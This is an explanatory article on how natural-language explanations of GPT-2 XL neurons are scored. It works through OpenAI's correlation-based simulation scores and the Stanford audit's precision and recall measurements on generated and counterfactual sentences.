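# Precision and recall of language-model neuron explanations on held-out and counterfactual inputs

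## Neuron labels, simulation scores, precision and recall

A neuron label is a short description, in ordinary language, of the inputs that activate one unit of a neural network. Typical labels are "days of the week" and "color-related words". Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, write these labels to try to understand a model one part at a time. Their papers mostly call them "explanations". The largest early collection came from OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. They scored each label by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's behaviour from the label alone.

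Later the same year, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 of the best-scoring labels, each with a GPT-4 score of at least 0.8, and tested them on other sentences. They found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. On average, the neuron activated on about two thirds of the inputs that fitted its label, and the label covered half of the inputs that activated the neuron. The GPT-4 scores and these results can both be right because they measure different things.

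### Neurons and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; GPT-2 splits "Einstein" into "E" and "instein". Each token passes through a series of layers, and each layer contains many neurons. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function that turns strongly negative sums into roughly zero and leaves large positive sums almost unchanged. The resulting number is the neuron's activation on that token. Many neurons stay at or near zero for long runs of tokens and occasionally spike.

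Earlier tokens also affect the sum, so the same word can produce a spike in one sentence and none in another. This makes a label such as "days of the week" a stronger claim than it looks, because it means that the neuron spikes on day names in every sentence and on nothing else.

OpenAI's announcement gave a safety reason for wanting the 307,200 labels. It said that a model's outputs may not reveal whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception, and that examining its internals might. People had done this work by hand, reading the texts that activate a neuron and guessing what they have in common, but nobody can do that for a network with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Huang and colleagues add bias detection and model editing as possible uses. All of these uses require the labels to be true. An engineer who switches off the "days of the week" neuron to change how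 a model handles dates won't get the intended result if the neuron mostly activates on something else.

### How OpenAI wrote and scored its labels

OpenAI's method uses language models in three roles. The subject model, here GPT-2 XL, contains the neurons to be labeled. The explainer writes the labels, and the simulator tries to predict the neurons' activations from them. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was both the explainer and the simulator.

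The procedure starts by collecting text that activates the neuron strongly. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes on the method, describes running the subject model on 50,000 pieces of text and keeping the 20 that activated the neuron most. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) built on OpenAI's released code to study its own models, and gave the explainer only the top five excerpts, each 64 tokens long. Either way, the explainer is given only text that activates the neuron near the top of its range. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI also tried random excerpts but got better labels from the most strongly activating ones.

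The explainer then receives the excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation beside it. OpenAI's code first rescales the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, so that neurons with small and large raw values look alike. GPT-4 reads the list and completes a sentence about what the neuron is looking for, and the completion is the label. Most of the 64 tokens in an excerpt will be at or near zero, but the neuron activates somewhere in every excerpt. The explainer therefore has little evidence of how broad the label should be. OpenAI's team ran into this problem, and the credits of Bills and colleagues record that Leo Gao was the first to notice that the labels were overly broad.

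In the simulation step, GPT-4 receives the label and a passage of text, without the real activations, and predicts the activation on every token. The prompt begins with worked examples for other neurons and a note that most activations will be 0. For each token, the code averages the whole numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator assigns to each. In an example from the release file *neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py*, the simulator assigns 10 percent to 0, 70 percent to 1 and 20 percent to 2, so the predicted activation is 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.1. The average reflects the simulator's uncertainty, so a token with equal probability on 0 and 10 gets a prediction of 5.

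There are two ways to run this step. The slower one sends a separate prompt for each token. The faster one sends the whole passage in a single prompt, with "unknown" in place of every activation, and reads the model's probabilities for the possible activation values at each position.

The last step compares prediction with reality. OpenAI's score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of numbers. Write aᵢ for the real activation on token i, sᵢ for the simulated one, and ā and s̄ for their averages over all the tokens. Then

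r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² ]

The numerator grows when both lists are above or below their averages on the same tokens. The denominator scales the result to between −1 and 1. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

A hypothetical neuron labeled "days of the week" has an activation of 4 on "Monday" and 2 on "Tuesday" in the six-token text "We meet on Monday or Tuesday". The simulator, whose only information about the neuron is its label, predicts 9 for both.

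| Token | Real activation (a) | Simulated (s) | a − ā | s − s̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| meet | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| on | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| Monday | 4 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| or | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | 6 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

The averages are 1 and 3. The squared deviations add up to 14 for the real activations and 108 for the simulated ones, so r = 36 / √(14 × 108) = 36 / 38.9, or about 0.93. The score falls 0.07 short of 1 because the simulator predicted two equal spikes, when one was really half the size of the other. Correlation ignores the units on either side, so r would still be 0.93 if the simulator had predicted 1 instead of 9 for both days. This suits the method, since the scale from 0 to 10 is arbitrary and the file just mentioned compares it directly with raw activations. If the neuron had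 stayed at zero on "Tuesday", the label would be wrong about one of the two tokens it picks out, and r would drop to 0.63.

The code computes a single correlation over the tokens of all the scoring excerpts together, which differs from averaging the correlations of the separate excerpts, as noted in a comment in the file. The difference matters for excerpts on which the neuron never activates. The correlation for such an excerpt alone is undefined, because every aᵢ equals ā and the formula divides zero by zero. When the excerpts are pooled, it still affects the score, because a simulator that predicts spikes there gets a lower one. If the neuron is at zero in all of the excerpts, the pooled score is also undefined, and the code allows for that case. The code also stores R² and a measure based on absolute differences, but it returns the correlation as the preferred score.

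The score depends a good deal on which excerpts go into the pool. Random excerpts show how the label does on the sort of text that the model learned from, and Bai and Ma used five of them for this version of the score. But many neurons are nearly always off, so a small random sample may not activate them at all. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit that activates only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01 percent of all tokens. (Their units are features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a layer's activations into finer parts, but the point holds for neurons too.) Five excerpts of 64 tokens make 320 tokens. If the mentions fall at random, the chance that even one turns up is about 3 percent. In the other 97 percent of samples, the unit never activates, so there is nothing to correlate, however good the label is.

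OpenAI's remedy was top-and-random sampling, which pools five excerpts drawn from those that activate the neuron most strongly with five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues describe the published scores as coming from such a set of ten. The strong excerpts guarantee some activation spikes to predict, and the random ones supply ordinary text on which a simulator can wrongly predict spikes. Atkinson and Feucht mention a second motive. A polysemantic neuron, one that activates on several unrelated things, may have no simple label that covers everything it does, and scoring on the strongest excerpts shows how well the method would work without that problem. Bai and Ma relay a warning that the mixture tends not to penalize overly broad labels.

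Scores also depend on which excerpts are used for scoring. When Bai and Ma scored a twelve-layer model with the GPT-2 design, the average over its layers was 0.063 with top-and-random sampling and 0.027 with random excerpts only. They used much smaller models than GPT-4 as explainer and simulator, so these low scores are weak evidence about OpenAI's labels. The gap between the scores is more informative, since only the scoring text changed.

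### What OpenAI said of its own labels

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, that the method did worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain, and that GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than people did. For example, Atkinson and Feucht report an average top-and-random score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, and it took this to mean that, according to GPT-4, their labels "account for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or roughly one neuron in 180. OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

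The words "according to GPT-4" and "top-activating" both limit the claim. A score of 0.8 depends on how one particular simulator interpreted the label, and a vague phrase that GPT-4 happens to interpret correctly will score as well as an exact one. Atkinson and Feucht report that in OpenAI's checks, human raters preferred the labels with higher scores, and the correlation was a reasonable substitute for ablation scoring, a more compute-intensive test that replaces the real activations inside the model with the simulated ones. Both checks suggest that the score tracks something about quality, but neither lets us read 0.8 as an error rate.

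OpenAI also listed reasons why a label could fail regardless of its score. Some neurons may be too complicated for a short phrase, either because they are polysemantic or because they represent a concept that people have no word for. A label also describes only the text before an activation, not the activation's effects. A neuron that activates on full stops might help capitalize the next word, or it might help track the number of sentences. The third reason is the most relevant to the Stanford audit. The method looks for patterns in activations without finding the mechanism that produces them, so even a high-scoring label could do very badly on out-of-distribution text, meaning text unlike what the method used. OpenAI had no figure for how often this happens. One can read the audit as a first attempt to measure it, at least for sentences written for the test.

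These numbers are dated. GPT-2 XL was already an old model in 2023, and far stronger models than GPT-4 could write the labels today. OpenAI found that scores rose with a more capable explainer, and also when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples to a label and revised it after seeing how the neuron behaved on them. The method is still used. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability data, has a modified version called *np_token-act-pair-logits*; changes in May 2025 added information about which output words a unit favours and told the explainer to be more concise. Zhang and Wang still refer to labelling from strong examples, followed by a check on other inputs, as the standard pipeline, and they trace it to OpenAI's paper. Other researchers have criticised the use of a single short phrase as a label. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that splits a neuron's behaviour into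 clusters and labels each separately, so one neuron might have a label for causation and another for the use of prepositions.

### Precision, recall and F1

A correlation summarizes how two lists of numbers move together, but someone using a label usually wants to know how often the neuron activates when the label fits, and how often the label fits when the neuron activates. These can differ, and the standard measures for them are precision and recall, respectively.

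Precision and recall both require yes-or-no answers to two questions about each test input: whether the label fits it and whether the neuron activates on it. The following invented results are for 100 sentences tested on the "days of the week" neuron.

| | Neuron activates | Neuron does not activate |
|---|---|---|
| Label fits the input | 24 (true positives) | 6 (false positives) |
| Label does not fit | 16 (false negatives) | 54 (true negatives) |

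Precision stays in the top row. The label fits 30 sentences and the neuron activates on 24 of them, so precision is 24/30 = 0.80. Recall stays in the left-hand column. The neuron activates on 40 sentences and the label fits 24 of them, so recall is 24/40 = 0.60. With TP, FP and FN for the number of true positives, false positives and false negatives, the definitions are

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

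recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.69. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so a label with very low recall gets a low F1 even if its precision is perfect. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55 but F1 is 0.18.

When a neuron label is scored, the label serves as the prediction and the neuron's actual activation as the ground truth. This is easy to reverse, because in most uses of these terms a model makes predictions about the world. A false positive is therefore an error in the label, which predicted an activation that did not occur. Huang and colleagues call false positives Type I errors. They call false negatives, where the neuron activates on something outside the label, Type II errors.

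The formulas for precision, recall and F1 all leave out the 54 true negatives, which is an advantage when scoring neuron labels. If we added 1,000 sentences that contain no day name and leave the neuron inactive, the share of correct predictions would rise from 78 to 98 percent, even though the label would be no better at predicting difficult cases. Precision, recall and F1 would not change. The share of correct predictions can be very high for almost any narrow label on almost any rarely active neuron, even a label that fits no text at all.

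The experimenter has to choose what counts as activating. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), which compares 18 ways of scoring labels, uses a stricter rule for highly activating inputs and counts only a top fraction of the neuron's activations. In the earlier example, raising the threshold from zero to 3 lowers the label's precision on that sentence from 1 to 0.5, because "Monday" (4) still counts as activating the neuron but "Tuesday" (2) no longer does. Correlation has the advantage of needing no threshold, but a reader cannot tell from an r of 0.8 how often the label is wrong.

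Oikarinen and colleagues use a small example from image models, where the same measures apply, to show why neither precision nor recall is enough on its own. A test set has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates only on the first three, so the right label is "pet". The table compares that label with three others. The precision and recall figures come from their paper, and F1 is calculated from them.

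| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The label "dog" is too narrow. Its precision is perfect because the neuron activates on every dog, but its recall is lower because it leaves out the cat. "Animal" is too broad. Its recall is perfect because it covers all three pictures that activate the neuron, but its precision is lower because it also covers a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, on which the neuron is inactive. "Dog", "cat" and "pet" tie for the highest precision, and "pet" and "animal" tie for the highest recall, so neither metric alone identifies "pet" as the best label. Only "pet" has the highest F1.

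A popular way to check a label is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label describes them. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this check measures only recall, so it cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal" in the example. The raters would see two dogs and a cat, and they would correctly agree that all three are animals. Being more careful would not help them, because they never see the flamingo. The same problem affects anyone who judges a label by reading only a neuron's top excerpts.

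Precision and recall depend on the test set as well as the label. Replacing the bear, the monkey and the flamingo with three bicycles gives "animal" a perfect score on every measure. Adding 94 more flamingos to the original six pictures instead lowers its precision from 0.50 to 0.03, even though the label's meaning hasn't changed. To interpret a reported precision of 0.64, readers therefore need to know where the test inputs came from.

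### Held-out and counterfactual inputs

At a minimum, the test inputs must be held out, meaning they were not used to write the label. Oikarinen and colleagues require this for any evaluation because a description fitted to a few examples may fit only those. If the explainer saw five excerpts, all about Monday meetings, the label "meetings on Mondays" would describe them perfectly. Only by testing the label on other text could we find that the neuron also activates on text about Saturdays at the beach.

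Held-out text from the same source as the original excerpts shares their patterns, so it can fail to expose a wrong label. In ordinary English text, for example, day names are capitalised and often follow the word "on". A neuron that activated on any capitalised word after "on" would look much like a "days of the week" neuron across a lot of held-out text, and that label would score fairly well despite being wrong about what triggers the neuron.

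A counterfactual input tests for this kind of coincidence. The tester changes a sentence in one respect, chosen so that the label's prediction changes. For example, "The shop opens on Monday" becomes "The shop opens on Broadway". The label predicts that the neuron will activate on "Monday" and stay inactive throughout the second sentence. If the neuron activates on both "Monday" and "Broadway", its activation does not depend on the day name. If it activates on "Monday" but not on "Broadway", that word must cause the difference, because the rest of the sentence is the same, but the tester needs more pairs to find out which property of the word is responsible.

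A new counterfactual pair is also held-out input, so the two terms overlap, but the two kinds of test have different uses. Held-out text drawn from a corpus can estimate how often a label would be wrong in ordinary use, because easy and difficult cases appear about as often as they do in real writing. A set of counterfactual pairs cannot provide that estimate because the tester decides how many difficult cases it contains, and low precision on a set full of them may be a poor guide to precision on ordinary text. The pairs can, however, distinguish a label that names what activates the neuron from one that names something that usually appears alongside it.

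## Turning a label into a claim that can be tested

Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger, Karel D'Oosterlinck, Zhengxuan Wu and Christopher Potts carried out the Stanford audit. All five were at Stanford University, though Geiger also belonged to the Pr(Ai)²R Group and D'Oosterlinck to Ghent University. They published it in December 2023 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, seven months after OpenAI's labels came out. They thank William Saunders and Henk Tillman, two of OpenAI's authors, for discussing the test framework with them.

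Outsiders could run such a test because OpenAI released more than the labels. According to OpenAI's description of the data, copied on the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, each neuron has a scored label with its simulation results and a collection of texts with the neuron's activation on every token. The texts include those that activate the neuron most strongly, some from lower bands of activation, and some chosen at random. GPT-2 XL is also public, so anyone can give it a new sentence and measure a neuron's activation.

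### Which labels the audit tested

Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall on 300 neurons drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 percent. A poor result on the highest-scoring labels is hard to dismiss, and these were also the labels that people were most likely to trust. Around the same time, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) rated new labels partly by how close their wording came to that of OpenAI's high-scoring labels, on the grounds that a high score indicated an accurate description.

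The audit has no precision or recall figures for the other 99.4 percent of labels, although its separate test of whether neurons affect the model's output did include lower-scoring ones. Lower-scoring labels presumably have lower precision and recall. The sample probably also provides little evidence about the model's later layers, because Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers, and a random draw from the top 1,700 is likely to be similar. Depth matters because the same label can describe quite different neurons in different layers. Huang and colleagues suggest that a first-layer neuron labelled "numerical values" may detect a number, while a middle-layer neuron with that label compares two numbers. Lee and colleagues drew the same number of neurons from each of the 48 layers for some of their own experiments, and doing so here would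 have covered the later layers better.

Because the score is noisy, some labels also pass the threshold by luck. Lee and colleagues picked neurons with published scores above 0.35 and had GPT-4 write new labels using OpenAI's prompt. The new labels averaged 0.23. Luck is only one possible reason for the drop, since the simulator was a version of GPT-3.5 and the published labels had gone through extra refinement. Still, the audit's 300 labels probably include some that reached 0.8 because the sampled excerpts happened to favour them.

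### From a phrase to a list of strings

Comparing the wording of two labels doesn't test either one against the neuron. It also doesn't distinguish high-scoring neurons from random ones very well. With OpenAI's prompt, Lee and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.88 for the 1,000 best-scoring neurons and 0.82 for neurons picked at random. To test a label against the neuron, someone first has to decide what the label covers.

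A language model receives only text, so Huang and colleagues treat the meaning of a label as a set of strings. For the label "years between 2000 and 2003", the set contains every way of referring to one of the four years, such as "2003" or "the year before 2002". This set is infinite and can't be tested in full, so they replace it with a finite list: "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003".

The tester then adds strings from outside the set, such as "pizza" and "$5.75", to catch activations that the label doesn't predict. Write Q for all the test strings, a(q) for the neuron's activation on string q, and ⟦E⟧ for the label's set. The claim is

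for every q in Q, a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧

The "if" half means that the neuron activates on everything in the set, and precision measures how nearly that is true. The "only if" half means that it activates on nothing else, and recall measures that. With invented activations, the test might come out like this:

| String | In the set? | Activation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | yes | 3.1 | correct |
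| 2001 | yes | 2.4 | correct |
| 2002 | yes | 0 | Type I error |
| 2003 | yes | 1.8 | correct |
| pizza | no | 0 | correct |
| $5.75 | no | 0.6 | Type II error |

Taken literally, the claim is false, because a single mismatch refutes an "if and only if". Almost no label would meet that standard, so the audit reports error rates. The neuron activates on three of the four strings in the set, so precision is 0.75. Three of the four strings that activate it are in the set, so recall is also 0.75.

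One can also treat the neuron as a detector and measure how well it picks out the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this swaps precision and recall. Comparing papers therefore requires checking how each one defines the terms, since some earlier work on image models reports as "precision" what the audit calls recall.

Huang and colleagues call the exact membership of the finite list an important experimental detail. A neuron that spikes on "2001" may well ignore "two thousand and one", so if half the list consisted of years written out in words, precision could fall by half with no change to the neuron or the label. A list of years written in digits tests a narrower claim than the English phrase makes. Conversely, "the year before 2000" lies outside the set because it refers to 1999, but a neuron that responds to the digits "2000" would activate on it, and this would count as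 an error for the label.

A finite list also causes errors if the tester assumes that any string missing from it doesn't fit the label. Oikarinen and colleagues find this problem in several evaluations that use generated examples. The audit avoids it by using its generated lists only to measure precision. To measure recall, it has a language model judge separately whether each string that activates the neuron fits the label.

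The neuron outputs a value for every token, so the audit uses the largest value when a string is longer than one token. For example, GPT-2 splits "magenta" into "mag" and "enta", and a positive value on either piece counts as activation. This rule slightly favors labels that cover long words and phrases. If a neuron had a 10 percent chance of going slightly positive on any token by accident, a one-token string would count as activating it 10 percent of the time and a three-token string 27 percent.

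### Where the wording gives out

Even a simple label about years can be ambiguous. "Between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include the endpoints. Huang and colleagues include them. For a neuron that activates on all four years and nothing else, the label has a recall of 1 under their reading, but would have a recall of 0.5 if the endpoints were excluded.

Other labels are much harder to interpret precisely. In GPT-4's label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", the word "specifically" could restrict the label to periods or only give the main example. If the neuron activates only on periods and the test has equal numbers of periods, question marks and exclamation marks, the label's precision is 1 if it covers only periods and 0.33 if it covers all three marks. The label "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" is arguably worse, because "mostly" describes a proportion, so the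 label doesn't define a set of strings.

Many labels are also ambiguous because they use the phrase "related to", which Huang and colleagues found in more than 30 percent of them, or over 90,000. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. "Words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" could mean words that begin with those two letters, or it could mean negative prefixes in general, including "un" and "non". An engineer who has only the file of 307,200 labels can't tell which meaning was intended, and asking GPT-4 again may only produce another guess, since it wrote each label from a handful of excerpts.

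The audit had to interpret each label, and it mostly used GPT-3.5 to do so. A manual check found that over 95 percent of the resulting test sentences were valid. Most of the mistakes involved labels about form, such as spelling, because the model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters. For those labels the team used regular expressions, which are patterns that a program matches against text character by character. A pattern for "an" at the start of a word always matches "answer" and never "banana". But someone has to decide whether the label refers to letters or to negation before writing the pattern.

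Huang and colleagues left out strings that fitted a label on one interpretation but not on another. Precision is calculated only over strings that fit the label, so leaving out the doubtful ones has the same effect as reading the label narrowly. This probably raises precision, since a neuron is likely to be less reliable on borderline cases than on central ones. For recall, suppose that a neuron activates on ten strings, of which five fit the label, three clearly don't and two are doubtful. Recall is 0.50 if the doubtful strings count as not fitting the label, 0.70 if they count as fitting it, and 5/8, or about 0.63, if they are left out.

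Excluding the doubtful sentences probably didn't change the audit's averages much. If they were all among the roughly 5 percent that failed the manual check, putting them back could only move a precision of 0.64 to between about 0.61 and 0.66. But because the averages describe clear-cut cases, they don't show whether the "pizza and related food items" neuron responds to pasta, and people who use the labels can't exclude such cases.

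### English or a formal language

Huang and colleagues argue that if English needs fixed rules to resolve these difficulties, it may be better to adopt a language that already has exact meanings, such as a programming language. One such rule might be that "specifically" always narrows a label. People would have to learn the rules before they could read the labels, and English would lose its main attraction.

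English also has advantages, some of which Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They grant that it is intuitive and expressive, and that vagueness and dependence on context help a small vocabulary cover so much. The case for a formal language is strongest for labels about form. A program for "color-related words" would need either a list of colors, which fails on any color its writer forgot, or a language model to judge each word, which makes the label vague again. The English label extends to words that nobody listed. Huang and colleagues accept that labels like OpenAI's can help people explore hypotheses about a model. A vague phrase is good enough for that, but relying on one to edit a model is riskier.

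### The activation threshold

The other half of the claim, "the neuron activates", also needs a definition. Under the audit's rule, a neuron activates when its value is above zero, which in GPT-2 means that its weighted sum is positive. An activation of 0.01 therefore counts as much as one of 8.

This is a demanding standard for labels that GPT-4 wrote from extreme cases. According to Lee and colleagues, OpenAI ran 60,000 excerpts through the model and showed GPT-4 the five with the highest activations. Some later work builds this restriction into its definitions. *NeuronScope*, for example, characterizes a neuron only by the texts that produce large activations. A threshold of zero requires no tuning, though, and weak activations still feed into the layers above. Switching a neuron off removes its weak activations along with its strong ones.

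The choice can change the results a good deal. Take an invented neuron labelled "color-related words" and nine test strings:

| String | Fits the label? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| green | yes | 5.0 |
| blue | yes | 4.2 |
| violet | yes | 3.1 |
| silver | yes | 0.6 |
| magenta | yes | 0 |
| harbour | no | 3.4 |
| ladder | no | 0.5 |
| invoice | no | 0.3 |
| Tuesday | no | 0.2 |

With the threshold at zero, the neuron activates on four of the five colours, so precision is 0.80. It activates on eight strings in all, so recall is 4/8 = 0.50. Raising the threshold to 1 removes "silver" and three of the four other strings. Precision falls to 3/5 = 0.60 and recall rises to 3/4 = 0.75. At a threshold of 4, only "green" and "blue" remain, so precision is 0.40 and recall is 1. F1 rises from 0.62 to 0.67, then falls to 0.57.

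Raising the activation threshold can never raise precision, because the number of strings that fit the label stays fixed while fewer of them count as active. A stricter threshold therefore could not have improved the audit's precision of 0.64 on the same sentences. Recall can rise or fall. It rises if strings that don't fit the label mostly activate the neuron more weakly than strings that do, so a stricter threshold might have raised the audit's recall of 0.50.

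In one variant of the audit, the team fitted a linear rule to the activations instead of using zero as the threshold. For a single neuron, this amounts to learning the threshold from data. Mean F1 rose only from 0.56 to 0.60, so the choice of zero doesn't seem to account for most of the errors. The check isn't conclusive, because the team had found its recall sentences by searching for activations above zero.

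Oikarinen and colleagues use a top-fraction rule, such as the top 5 percent of activations, which sets a different threshold for each neuron. This handles differences in scale but creates a problem for neurons that rarely activate. If a neuron responds to one token in 10,000, the top 5 percent of 10,000 tokens includes 500, and 499 of them are noise. A neuron that is positive on 30 percent of tokens would lose five sixths of its positive activations. Oikarinen and colleagues tune the fraction on a small group of neurons and acknowledge that no single value works well for all. They also compared scoring methods on neurons whose function they already knew, measuring how consistently each method ranked correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation scored 0.88 out of 1 and F1 scored 0.81. They think F1 scored lower because its yes-or-no cut discards information.

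Tests can also sample the whole activation range instead of relying on a single threshold. The research group EleutherAI tests labels for sparse autoencoder features on examples from each tenth of the range, along with text that doesn't activate the feature. This can show whether a label is accurate only near the top of the range.

A threshold of zero is also sensitive to small numerical errors. In August 2023 OpenAI reported that it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of their activation function, which made the activations it had used slightly wrong. For GPT-2 small, the only size for which it gave figures, the median error was 0.009 and one value in a hundred was off by more than 0.08. Errors of that size hardly affect a correlation that depends on large spikes, but they can make an inactive neuron count as active when the threshold is zero. The rule would need to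 change for many newer language models. Their neurons multiply two sums together and can output large negative numbers as well as large positive ones, and a threshold of zero would count a strong negative response as no activation.

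## Measuring precision on newly written sentences

To measure a label's precision, a tester needs text that fits the label, and a corpus may contain very little of it. Huang and colleagues had a language model write the text instead. This let them test rare strings as easily as common ones. New sentences are also very unlikely to repeat the excerpts that GPT-4 used to write the label.

### From a label to a percentage

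GPT-3.5 wrote the sentences in two steps. The first prompt gave it the label and asked for 20 examples of one or two words each. For the label "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", the list starts with "grateful" and "thankful", goes on to "crucial" and "vital", and ends with "ignore" and "forgive". The second prompt asked for a coherent sentence around each example, with the example marked by asterisks and not placed at the start of the sentence. One of the results was "Time management is key to achieving success in any endeavor."

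The team then ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL and counted how many activated the neuron on the marked word or phrase. If 13 of a label's 20 sentences did, the label's precision was 0.65. For 300 labels, this comes to about 6,000 sentences, minus the few the team threw out after its manual check.

The published example shows how much the measured precision depends on GPT-3.5's choices. The list contains "crucial" twice, so it has only 19 different words. Three of the 20 sentences begin with the marked word despite the instruction, which leaves no earlier text for the neuron to respond to. Ten of the words are about importance, five are about appreciation, and five are about overlooking. A neuron that activated only on words for importance would therefore have a precision of 0.50. If GPT-3.5 had divided the list evenly between the three ideas, the same neuron and label would have scored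 about 0.33, and the label doesn't specify which mixture is right.

### The result

Average precision was 0.64, but it was higher for labels about form, such as spelling (0.78), than for other labels (0.62). If every label counts equally, these averages imply that about one label in eight was about form, so the 0.78 rests on roughly 40 labels. One likely reason for the gap is that a label about form picks out a more clearly defined set. For example, whether a word begins with "an" is unambiguous, and the neuron can often detect this from the word's own tokens. A label about meaning usually covers many words that look nothing alike, in contexts that change their sense. Neurons with labels about form still failed to activate on more than one sentence in five.

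### Labels that are too broad

When precision is low, the neuron ignores part of what its label covers. Huang and colleagues give examples of sentences that did and didn't activate the labelled neuron, including these:

| Label | Neuron activates | Neuron does not activate |
|---|---|---|
| color-related words | "shades of violet and pink" | "shades of magenta" |
| technology-related words, specifically focusing on Linux and robots | "Raspberry Pi" | "Ubuntu" |
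| verbs related to movement or running out of something | "run to the store" | "evade capture" |
| the word "most" and words related to comparison | "for most people" | "the most talented artist" |
| years, specifically four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" |
| reflexive pronouns related to people or entities | "They blamed themselves" | "She prepared herself" |

"Magenta" is clearly a color word, so the neuron's failure to respond to it means that the label "color-related words" is too broad. The neuron may respond only to common color names, or only to those that GPT-2 encodes as a single token. Either label would be narrower and more accurate, but we can't tell which is right from one failure.

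Some of these failures are stronger evidence against the label than others. "Evade" is a borderline verb of movement, and GPT-3.5 arguably interpreted the label too broadly. But Ubuntu is a version of Linux, which the label specifically mentions. The neuron doesn't activate on Ubuntu, though it does on Raspberry Pi, a small computer that often runs Linux. Someone who used this neuron to detect mentions of Linux would miss one of the most obvious cases.

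The "most" neuron activates where "most" means the majority but not where it forms a superlative, although the superlative is the use that involves comparison. Removing words from the label wouldn't correct this, because the label would have to describe how the word is used. The "days of the week" label would need the same kind of change, because that neuron depends on the word before the day.

The last two rows suggest narrower labels, such as "years in the twentieth century" and "plural reflexive pronouns". These labels are guesses, because the sentences in each row also differ in other ways. Another neuron, whose label covers the names of scientists, activates on "Einstein" but not on "Stephen Hawking", and it is hard to think of a sensible label that would separate two famous physicists. The team picked all of these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common each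 kind of failure is.

A later experiment found signs that other labels are also too broad. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features of sparse autoencoders, the finer units mentioned earlier, without using labels. They showed a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature, asked it for ten similar texts, and counted how many of those activated the feature. In early trials they also included an automatically written label in the prompt, and the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they attributed the drop to overly general labels, which led the model to write texts outside the range that the feature responds to.

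### How the writing affects the figure

GPT-3.5 will probably list "green" before "taupe" when prompted for color words. This raises measured precision if neurons respond more reliably to typical members of a category, which seems likely when GPT-4 wrote the labels from the excerpts that activated them most strongly. The limit of one or two words has a similar effect because it rules out most indirect references, such as "the year before 2002". Later prompts are meant to elicit a wider range. The prompt in *SAEExplainer* (2026) specifies varied contexts and different aspects of the pattern, but it also requires every sentence to match the label unambiguously, which excludes borderline cases.

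The list can also make precision lower than it would be on ordinary text, because each word usually counts once, however common it is. If a neuron activates on ten common colors but not on ten rare ones, its precision on a list of all 20 is 0.50. In a corpus where the common ten make up 95 percent of all color words, its precision would be 0.95. The audit's 0.64 is therefore closer to measuring what share of the words fitting a label activate the neuron than how often the label would mislead someone reading ordinary text.

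Missing context lowers precision, because a neuron may activate only when certain words appear earlier in the text, and a generated sentence may not contain them. Tian and colleagues found that many features stopped activating on their own excerpts when these were cut to ten tokens on either side. They kept only features that still activated on at least 90 percent of the shortened excerpts and that were common enough to supply 15 of them. Together, the two filters removed 35 percent of the features on average in the smaller autoencoders and 79 percent in the largest.

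Such a miss fairly counts against a label that omits a condition the neuron needs. If a neuron labeled "years" activates only in a particular context, the label is incomplete and should score lower. Counting the miss may be unfair when the label states the context, as "numbers in sports scores" does. The audit's second prompt contained only the list of words and not the label, so GPT-3.5 could have put "3–2" into a sentence about a committee vote. Unless the manual check caught that sentence, the neuron's failure to activate would count against the label even though the error was in the sentence.

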